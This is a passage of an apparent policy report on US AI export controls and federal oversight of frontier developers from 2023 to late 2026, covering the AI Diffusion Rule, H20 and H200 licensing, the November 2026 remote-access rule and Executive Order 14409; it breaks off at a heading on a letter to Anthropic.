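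The duties were lighter in practice than some critics suggested. BIS estimated that the quarterly survey would have reached at most 15 companies, and it would have delayed none of them. Chilson told Congress that the order contained 136 requirements, but most of them applied to federal agencies. His more important worry was that if a president can use a defence production law to monitor one industry for broad social risks, a later president can do the same to another.

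The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* made the related argument that presidents who stretch the Act put its legitimate emergency uses at risk, and it urged Congress to consider targeted reforms before renewing the Act. One reply is that Congress can limit the Act's power to collect information at each renewal, and could have excluded AI from it. That answers the worry about permanent overreach better than the worry about a president who stretches the Act between renewals.

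### Where the law left a choice

Biden based the cloud rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president prohibit transactions involving foreign interests after declaring a national emergency. He could therefore have tried to bar Chinese companies from training large models in American data centres, but he asked only for reports on those training runs. Neither a lack of legal power nor Republican resistance to restricting China explains that choice.

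The domestic threshold supports the same conclusion. Section 705 did not require Biden to set it as high as 10^26 operations, and he could have demanded reports on much smaller models. He could also have put pressure on developers without any new law by telling federal agencies to buy the most powerful models only after AISI had tested them, but his order set no such condition.

The law probably ruled out a compulsory licence, but officials did much less than it allowed. Strategy explains this better than lobbying does, at least on the public evidence. Officials wanted American developers to move fast, and they were willing to make Nvidia lose sales to protect the lead over China. The reluctance to license models outlasted the Biden administration. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier AI expressly rules out reading its voluntary framework as authority for mandatory licensing, according to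 Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

Early drafts of Biden's order could still change this explanation, especially if one of them contained a licensing scheme that was dropped after a meeting with companies. The public can begin requesting his presidential records in January 2030, although some may stay closed for another seven years.

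## Did the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 narrow the gap?

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended chip licensing from several dozen countries to the whole world and created the first American licence requirement for the weights of AI models. The next day Biden signed an order offering federal land for AI data centres, with terms that included government evaluations of the models there. Both measures put more demands on American AI companies than the reporting duty had, but neither required a company to get permission before training a model in the United States.

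### Three groups of countries

The rule applied to the upper tier of 3A090, which includes the A100 and the H100. BIS (2025) required a licence to send these chips anywhere, then eased the requirement according to where the buyer was and where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters.

- **Eighteen allies and partners:** Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and twelve countries in western and northern Europe. Companies based there could generally buy chips under a blanket exception.
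- **China, Macau and other places under American arms embargoes:** the presumption of denial continued.
- **Everywhere else:** BIS would presume approval until a country reached a cap on computing power, and then refuse.

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) puts the number of capped countries at about 120. They included India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

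Each country's cap was a TPP of 790 million for 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, which gives:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 50,000 chips

All the ordinary licences for India over three years would therefore have covered half the number of H100s in the Texas data centre from the earlier example. A government could double its cap by giving Washington security assurances.

Small orders needed no licence. Each buyer outside the embargoed group could receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year, equivalent to 1,700 H100s, which would have cost about $42 million. This was plenty for a university or an ordinary business. BIS combined the purchases of all companies with the same ultimate parent, so a buyer could not multiply its allowance by creating subsidiaries.

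A smuggler could still have used the rule's exemption for small orders to buy 170,000 H100s a year through 100 apparently unrelated shell companies. That is about as many chips as Epoch AI estimates smugglers got into China in 2024. Buyers had to sign certificates, which exporters had to send to BIS, but the exemption depended heavily on buyers telling the truth. It also relaxed the rules for some countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, where sellers had needed a licence to send even a single H100 since 2023.

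### Conditions for data-centre operators

Companies that wanted to build large data centres in the capped countries could apply to BIS for "validated end user" status. A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could get universal status and build in any country not under embargo. Other companies could apply for national status, one country at a time. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains that a company with national status could have acquired up to the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips through 2027. BIS set that limit one generation behind what it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models.

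A company with universal status could place no more than 25 percent of its computing power in countries outside the United States and the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any one of those countries. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. If it owned a million H100s, it could install up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in countries outside the allied group, of which up to 70,000 could be in India.

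The security standards were demanding. Data centres had to meet the requirements for the federal government's most sensitive unclassified cloud services, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server areas could not have windows. Operators needed round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. They also had to vet staff who could enter unescorted, exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government, and stop depending on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips and networking equipment.

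BIS paid particular attention to theft of model weights. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, so that its weights take up 2 terabytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds:

2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ (1.58 × 10^7 seconds) = about 127,000 bytes a second

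Many home internet connections are much faster than that, so the condition would have applied to almost any ordinary connection to the machines holding the weights.

Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* describes security conditions for data centres abroad, but the reporting conditions also covered the United States. Twice a year, an approved operator had to give BIS a breakdown of its AI computing power in the United States and everywhere else except the embargoed countries. BIS could also inspect its records. An American cloud company seeking universal status would have agreed to a regular inventory of its domestic chips when BIS had still not finalised its quarterly survey.

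Approved status was optional, though. An American company could instead apply for a licence for each order, with a presumption of approval. These licences would generally have lasted one year instead of the usual four, and covered only the quantity on a purchase order. Approved status would have been much more convenient for a company building data centres around the world, but a company that built only in the United States didn't need it.

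### A licence for model weights

BIS added a category, 4E091, to the control list for the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters needed a licence to send the weights abroad, and BIS would presume denial if the recipient or its parent company had its headquarters outside the United States and the 18 allies.

Suppose that the company in Texas had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under the rule, it could:

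- sell customers in Brazil access to the model over the internet without a licence;
- store a copy of the weights in its own data centre in Brazil, if the site met the main security standards;
- give a copy to a Brazilian company only with a licence that BIS would normally refuse, even if that company wanted to keep the copy in Germany; and
- publish the weights for anyone in the world to download.

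Before the AI Diffusion Rule, a company whose model crossed the 10^26 threshold only had to report it. The rule would have restricted what the company could do with the finished model, and violations would have carried the much heavier penalties of export law.

The control also affected cloud companies inside the United States. BIS warned them that if they helped a company from outside the allied group train a model covered by 4E091, there was a substantial risk that the customer would export the weights illegally. The cloud company should therefore ask about the customer's plans, because it could be liable for aiding a violation. A Chinese developer could still rent chips in the United States, but it normally could not have exported the weights of a very large closed model to China. Biden's 2023 order had called only for reports on this kind of customer.

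The rule also applied American export controls to the weights of covered models trained abroad, if the developer used advanced chips subject to those controls. Within the United States, however, BIS sought to avoid disrupting laboratories that employ foreign researchers. It exempted permanent regular employees of companies from the United States and the allied group from its licence requirement for "deemed exports".

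### Open models and training at home

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt even above the 10^26 threshold. Morrison Foerster attributes their exclusion to their smaller computational size, but that reason is incomplete because the threshold already excluded small models.

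The rule probably exempted open-weight models because export rules generally don't cover published technology, and changing that for model weights would have invited a free-speech lawsuit like the one over encryption software. Controlling weights that were already freely available would also have been useless. BIS exempted closed models less capable than the best open one for the same reason, since a foreign buyer could download something better. Any developer, including a Chinese one, could therefore have narrowed the American control by publishing the weights of a stronger model.

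BIS left out training in the United States partly because ECRA is an export law, but the exclusion also suited the rule's aims. The rule barred approved operators from training models covered by 4E091 outside the United States and the allied group, or for customers from outside those countries, unless BIS gave permission. They could still fine-tune an existing model outside those countries if this took no more than 25 percent of the original training operations. BIS wanted American companies that trained the largest models to do so at home or in an allied country, and requiring a licence for domestic training would have discouraged them from doing it at home.

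BIS treated foreign and domestic computing more equally when it was used to run finished models. It let approved operators sell this service abroad and wrote that it would prohibit such sales only if "equivalent restrictions" applied to computing resources in the United States.

### The order on federal land

On 14 January, Biden ordered the Departments of Defense and Energy each to look for at least three sites suitable for very large AI data centres (White House, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, 2025). Companies would compete for leases, pay for construction and aim to have the sites fully working by the end of 2027.

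The order came closer than any of Biden's other measures to making AISI's tests compulsory. A company that owned or operated one of these data centres would have to sign a memorandum with AISI to facilitate joint research on, and evaluations of, any model that it developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the site. It would also have to take part in recurring assessments of its models' implications for national security, and offer the government access to the models for national security work.

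Leaseholders would have to follow standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including protection for model weights, and AISI would help choose the standards. Leaseholders would also have to report who was investing in the site and in the models running there, and limit the involvement of anyone the departments considered a security risk. The White House advertised the order as one that "enhances AI safety".

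These duties would have been enforceable under a lease, unlike the voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. But the order didn't set a standard that a model had to pass, or require a company to delay a model that did badly. It also let the departments adjust the terms "as appropriate". Most importantly, a developer could avoid all of these duties by building on private land, as the company in Texas did.

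No company appears to have signed a lease on these terms. Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, according to the notes in Title 15, Chapter 119 of the U.S. Code.

### A wider gap or a narrower one?

The rule would arguably have widened the gap by extending licence requirements for chip exports to most of the world. In December 2024, a company could generally ship H100s to a country like Brazil without a licence. Under the rule, it would have needed a licence or an exemption, while a training run in Texas would still have needed neither.

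The gap in strictness concerns rivals, though, and Brazil isn't one. Chinese buyers already faced a presumption of denial, and the rule kept it. The rule would have affected China mainly indirectly, by making it harder for smugglers to buy chips in third countries and for Chinese companies to obtain the weights of the best closed models.

Domestically, the rule would have required American companies to protect model weights, account for their chips and keep half their computing power in the United States. These conditions were binding and addressed some of the same dangers as Executive Order 14110. But they applied only to companies with approved status, and the control on weights applied only when a company exported a model.

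The rule would therefore have narrowed the gap slightly for American companies that operated abroad or moved their model weights there, and hardly at all for those that trained and ran models at home. The weights control would also have covered very few models at first, because its threshold was 10^26 operations.

### Supporters and critics

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in a BIS press release that the rule would protect national security while "ensuring controls do not stifle innovation or US technological leadership". She argued that it also took account of allies' desire to share in the benefits of AI. Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 and asked the government to lower the small-order exemption because smugglers could exploit it.

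Nvidia opposed the rule when BIS announced it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret and that the rule would weaken American competitiveness. He also said it controlled technology already found in gaming computers. That objection was weaker, since exporters could use an exception to ship chips not meant for data centres to most of the world. The complaint about secrecy was fairer, since BIS put the rule into effect at once and took comments afterwards, until 15 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025).

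The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favours lighter regulation of technology, thought the rule would help China. Its vice president, Daniel Castro, argued that countries forced to choose between the United States and China might prefer the one that wasn't threatening to cut them off. China had few advanced chips to export in 2025 because its own companies were short of them. But a government planning data centres for the next decade could reasonably have worried about depending on a supplier that had just capped its purchases.

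The strongest argument for the rule was that smugglers were buying chips in countries where sellers needed no licence. Inventories kept by approved operators and inspections by BIS would have addressed this directly. The national caps were cruder, because they would also have limited honest buyers, and a smuggler needed only a small part of a country's allowance.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

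Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, and BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* (2025) allowed a year for three of the main security requirements. Biden therefore left Trump to enforce almost all of the rule.

On 13 May, two days before the first deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that officials were told not to enforce the rule, and that BIS planned to publish a formal notice and later a replacement.

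The formal notice took another eighteen months. Meanwhile, the rule stayed in the published regulations, and companies couldn't be sure which parts still counted because some parts repeated earlier BIS guidance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The chip controls had looked more durable than Biden's domestic orders because they were in binding regulations, but an announcement was enough to stop the government from applying this rule.

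BIS filed the formal rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule on 16 November 2026 as part of a new rule on remote access to chips, and the rescission took effect three days later. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that it abolished the country caps, the approval system for data centres and the 4E091 category for model weights. BIS kept an exception that lets private companies ship chips abroad for manufacturing, as well as the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the new rule's statement that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

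## How have the chip controls changed since January 2025?

Trump's officials kept most of Biden's chip controls, made exceptions in return for a share of the revenue, and in November 2026 extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. They reversed themselves more than once.

| Step | Kept from the Biden rules | Loosened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025: the H20 | Existing chip thresholds | Nothing | A licence requirement for the H20 and similar chips |
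| July and August 2025: H20 sales | Presumption of denial for the H100 and better chips | Officials agree to license the H20 | A 15 percent payment to the government |
| September 2025: subsidiaries | The Entity List | Nothing, until BIS suspended the new rule in November | Automatic coverage of listed companies' subsidiaries |
| January 2026: the H200 | The licence requirement, and presumption of denial for the newest chips | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips | A 25 percent tariff, testing and supply conditions |
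| November 2026: remote access | Licences for China and dozens of other countries | The unenforced worldwide licensing plan formally ends | Licences for large-scale renting and for five more countries |

### The H20 in 2025

When Trump took office, Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence because the chip's TPP was just under the limit. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need one indefinitely. Officials again acted through a notice to the company instead of a published rule. The requirement covered chips that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, which Biden's thresholds didn't cover. Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company expected up to $5.5 billion in charges for unsold stock and supplies it had promised to buy.

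The controls were now stricter than Biden had left them, but only for three months. In July, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States was not selling China its best chips and wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In August, Trump said Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales, down from the 20 percent he had first asked for.

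The payment was legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA forbids the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application. The companies' agreement to pay would be a weak defence, because the government was asking for the money while also deciding whether the sale could go ahead. Nvidia had little reason to sue, since it preferred selling chips and losing 15 percent to selling none.

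Critics were more worried about security. Twenty former officials and other specialists wrote to Lutnick in July 2025 to oppose the sales, noting that the H20 was good at running finished models. Paying the government a share of the price in August did not reduce any supercomputing risk the chip had posed in April.

Nvidia sold few H20s under the arrangement in its first months. Chinese regulators questioned the company about alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15 percent of that would be $7.5 million.

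### Six weeks of the subsidiaries rule

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. Until then, a listed company could often keep buying American goods through a legally separate subsidiary that was not itself on the list. BIS added listed companies' stakes together, so a distributor owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another was covered.

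The rule changed little for sales of the best AI chips to China, where every buyer already needed a licence. It mattered more for ordinary components and machines, and for subsidiaries in other countries. It made it much harder to evade the list by setting up a new company, but it also required exporters to trace their customers' owners, sometimes through several layers of holding companies.

China announced broad new controls on rare earths ten days later. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, both governments suspended their measures for a year, and the American suspension began on 10 November. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the two governments have since extended their tariff truce to 10 January 2027. BIS probably has not let the subsidiaries rule return in the meantime, though extending a tariff truce does not by itself keep an export rule suspended.

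The Trump administration had issued the rule itself, so this exchange removed no Biden-era control. But BIS had presented the rule as a way to close a security loophole, which the government then reopened as part of a trade deal.

### The H200 and the government's 25 percent

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, and therefore the same total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, but its memory is larger and faster.

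BIS put the new policy into a rule on 15 January 2026. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, whose memory runs at 4,800 gigabytes a second, qualifies, as does the H100. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips exceed both limits and still face a presumption of denial.

The exporter has to meet several conditions:

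- The chip is on sale in the United States, and exporting it will not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them.
- The total TPP of that product shipped to China is no more than half the total shipped to American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips.
- The buyer screens its own customers and has adequate security.

The testing condition also helps the government collect its share. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing, and Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on such imports on 14 January. An import tariff avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes more clearly than the H20 payment did. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes the result as a 25 percent cut of the revenue.

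### How many H200s reached China?

BIS approved far more chips than companies shipped. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, according to licensing records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee and cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Tencent accounted for 150,000 of these and Alibaba for 75,000. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

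If all the approved chips had been comparable to the H200, they would have had roughly four times the arithmetic power of all the H20s that China imported before April 2025. At $25,000 each, they would have cost $22 billion, and the government's 25 percent share would have been $5.5 billion.

None of the approved chips had shipped as of May. In July, Congress heard testimony that H200 exports had been "minimal". By November, Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. No exact public count seems to exist, but the number that reached China lawfully was almost certainly a small fraction of 880,000. Nvidia did earn $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China and the surrounding region in the three months to October 2026.

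The American conditions probably held up some orders. Beijing had also reportedly discouraged purchases to protect Chinese chipmakers, so the slow start is weak evidence of how strict BIS was. BIS had approved about two dozen Chinese buyers and server assemblers. According to Lau and colleagues, a New York Times investigation found that some had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military.

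### Is it safer to sell China older chips?

Trump gave his reasons again on 20 November 2026. He wanted China to get only "older chips" and said he would be willing to sell it none, but warned that China would then make its own, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Jensen Huang develops this argument further, saying that without competition from Nvidia, Huawei would have a protected home market in which to increase production and improve its chips.

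Critics answer that Huawei's main problem is a shortage of chips, not of customers. Chinese factories lack the best machines and enough high-bandwidth memory, so Huawei can probably sell every good AI chip it makes even if Nvidia is allowed to compete. On this view, H200s would add to China's computing power without displacing many Chinese chips. The critics have the better case in the short term. Over ten years, guaranteed customers might help Huawei a great deal, but Beijing seems willing to guarantee those customers regardless of US policy.

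The H200 is an older chip, but it is only one generation behind Blackwell. Trump told Fox News in November that the United States might also sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, CNA reports. Always selling China chips that are one generation old would keep it behind, but would also let its computing power grow quickly.

### The rule on rented chips

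Biden's controls covered the delivery of chips, so Chinese companies rented chips in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Some of those chips were probably smuggled to China, but many stayed in data centres that served Chinese customers.

BIS addressed this on 16 November 2026 with an interim final rule that took effect three days later. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives a "significant volume" of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of these places. National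 Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 758 chips

The Vanguard USA (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate of about 750 chips. At 40 percent efficiency, 758 H100s would take about ten and a half years to train a model with 10^26 operations. A Chinese company that stays below the threshold therefore can't train a very large model in a reasonable time, though it can adapt existing models or run them for customers.

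BIS counts "linked" sites together, meaning sites that share work as a single system. This should catch an operator that splits a training run across several buildings. It is less useful against a company that rents 700 chips from each of ten unrelated operators to run a finished model, because that work divides easily into separate jobs. BIS's explanation also refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another, so it is unclear whether several small Chinese customers of one data centre count separately or together.

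The control still applies after a chip is sold. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips to serve Japanese customers and later wants to serve a large Chinese customer instead, its operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case, so on paper a Chinese company has a better chance of renting a large number of Blackwell chips in Malaysia than of buying one.

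Chips used only for commercial recommendations, such as choosing products or videos for users, are exempt if the company files a report with BIS. The exemption doesn't apply if the same chips also train a chatbot. An outsider can't easily tell which way the chips are being used, so BIS will depend on what companies report.

### Five more countries

BIS also began requiring licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion to China. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Chips for companies that have American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports each month who bought the chips, how many they bought, how powerful the chips are and where they went.

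Suppose a Singaporean company wants 2,000 H200s, with a combined TPP of about 31.6 million, for a data centre in Malaysia and plans to rent them all to a developer in Hangzhou. The supplier needs a licence both because the chips are going to Malaysia and because the customer is Chinese. If the data centre were in Norway, the supplier would need a licence only because of the customer. If an American company owned the Malaysian site, the supplier could avoid the country requirement by filing the monthly reports, but it would still need a licence for the Hangzhou contract. If the data centre were in Texas, the supplier would apparently need no licence, because the rule covers exports and transfers abroad.

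Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are and whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't say, the supplier is presumed to know that the use is forbidden, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also covers a customer outside China that is training a model for a Chinese company. This makes it harder for suppliers to justify not asking, but a buyer can still lie about who controls it.

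Foundries face tighter rules too. They already had to presume that an advanced chip design was for AI, and BIS has now removed two ways of overcoming that presumption for designers from China, the five new countries and many others. These designers now generally need BIS's approval or must qualify for authorised status. Holland & Knight warn that advanced-chip designers in Israel, an American ally, cannot qualify as authorised and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

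### Was renting ever legal?

The October 2023 rule required licences for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Most companies took this to mean the buyer or recipient, but BIS now argues that the phrase always included a Chinese company that remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advised companies that had read the rule differently to report their own violations.

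This will be hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau as saying that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing that it needed new authority from Congress. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments "contestable".

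BIS has a stronger legal case for regulating future sales, because those sales are exports and BIS has long regulated exports according to their use. The legal risk is greater where the rule applies to a foreign operator that already owns its chips and only changes who can log in to them. A court would have to decide whether that change is a transfer of goods or a service.

### Why did the administration act in November 2026?

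BIS said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It called the new control a "logical extension" of the old ones, and warned that large models could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

Chinese companies had commonly rented access to restricted chips for years. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the Commerce Department let billions of dollars' worth of these chips go to data centres used by Chinese companies after it promised in early 2025 to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's press release stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed its release. Such a statement is unusual, and it fits reports of a cabinet split between Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has favoured selling chips to China,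 and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has been more hawkish.

A scandal at Nvidia had also made inaction harder to defend. Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of helping restricted chips reach China. American officials suspected she was a Chinese intelligence asset, but Huang says he never believed she was a spy. Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump lobbied the directors. On the day of his reinstatement, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List.

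In closed-door testimony on 1 December, Huang acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China but said the company had never knowingly sold to a customer that would divert them. Gregory Allen, who has since founded a technology analysis firm, told NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that billions of dollars' worth of the chips had reached China and that some were at military AI research organisations. He said Nvidia's export-control executives had admitted to him in 2025 that they had not read news reports about how smugglers worked.

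### After the Trump and Xi meeting

Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. They agreed to draw up a plan for stable relations and to cooperate more on AI, but China's account of the meeting did not mention chips. Trump did not withdraw the rule. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures that week if the two sides could not settle the matter, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China could again restrict the minerals that American manufacturers need.

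The next day Trump told reporters that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. That conflicts with BIS's new rule, which gives American companies easier access to chips in the five new countries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it is unclear how his comments might become policy.

Congress may now make the controls harder for a president to trade away. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill:

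- **The AI Overwatch Act** would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and restrict remote access to advanced chips.
- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require exported AI chips to have location tracking or another way of monitoring where they are.
- **The Match Act** would restrict sales of chipmaking machines by companies such as ASML of the Netherlands. American officials would negotiate with allies first, then impose the controls on foreign companies directly.

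Equipment makers won a concession on the last bill, which would let them service restricted machines in China with American permission instead of banning the work. Nvidia and other companies had argued that chip tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to install its own tracking software.

Congress had not passed the defence bill by 4 December, though it has passed one every year for half a century. The bill's 18-month bar on Blackwell-class chips would turn part of BIS's current licensing policy into law. It would apparently leave the H200, one generation older, to BIS's case-by-case review.

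## How have federal demands on domestic developers changed since January 2025?

Trump ended the federal reporting duty on his first day back in office and has since relied mostly on voluntary arrangements. The main exception came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and the company took both offline for everyone.

| Date | Measure | What it asks of developers | Promise or duty? |
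|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Revocation of Executive Order 14110 | Nothing; the reporting duty ends | Neither |
| August 2024 to May 2026 | Testing agreements | Access for government testers | Promise |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days of early access to models with advanced hacking skills | Promise, on unpublished terms |
| 12 to 30 June 2026 | Letter to Anthropic | A licence before any foreign person can use two models | Duty, with criminal penalties |
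| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord | Internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight | Promise |

### What ended and what survived

After Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, developers no longer had to tell the government about their largest training runs, safety tests or computing clusters. The government appears not to have surveyed AI developers again after January 2024. Trump could still have demanded reports by issuing his own order under the Defense Production Act, which the revocation didn't change. Instead he commissioned an "AI Action Plan" and, in December 2025, told federal agencies to challenge state AI regulations, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) recounts.

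The voluntary testing begun under Biden expanded after his compulsory requirements ended. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it within NIST. CAISI already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026), a machine-written news report from Machine Herald. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a better source, confirms that CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers and that its tests concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

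### The order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the outgoing head of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, soon called in Wall Street's chief executives to warn them about it, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. Trump planned to sign an order on such models on 21 May, but cancelled the ceremony because he feared the order would hinder America's lead over China. That draft would have given the government 90 days of early access. Trump signed a revised version twelve days later, and the only substantive change Davis Wright Tremaine found was a reduction of the period to 30 days.

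The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to set the level of skill at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, makes the decision and must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.

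Biden's main threshold was a public number that developers could check in advance, whereas Trump's depends on what a model can do. Trump's threshold tracks the danger more closely and can cover a small model that is very good at hacking. But the benchmarks are secret, so developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify, as Ropes & Gray warns, and the public can't comment on where officials set the threshold. Trump's order is also narrower than Biden's, because the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model.

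A participating developer gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together. For example, if a developer plans to release a model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. The order sets no standard that a model must pass and doesn't let officials postpone a launch.

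Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore can't use the voluntary framework as a basis for licensing, but Section 5 expressly preserves their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used some of those powers ten days later.

The White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach. But he told CBN that leaving so much to the NSA's director set a "dangerous precedent", because the government could use the power against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over a contract.

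### The August framework

Officials finished the framework at the start of August, roughly on time. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House presented it to selected companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while others did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and no public text seems to have appeared since.

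Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train a model to do well or badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the rules for choosing partners or protecting companies' secrets. Without the text, outsiders also can't tell whether a company that has joined may leave, or what happens if it launches a model against officials' advice.

### The letter to Anthropic

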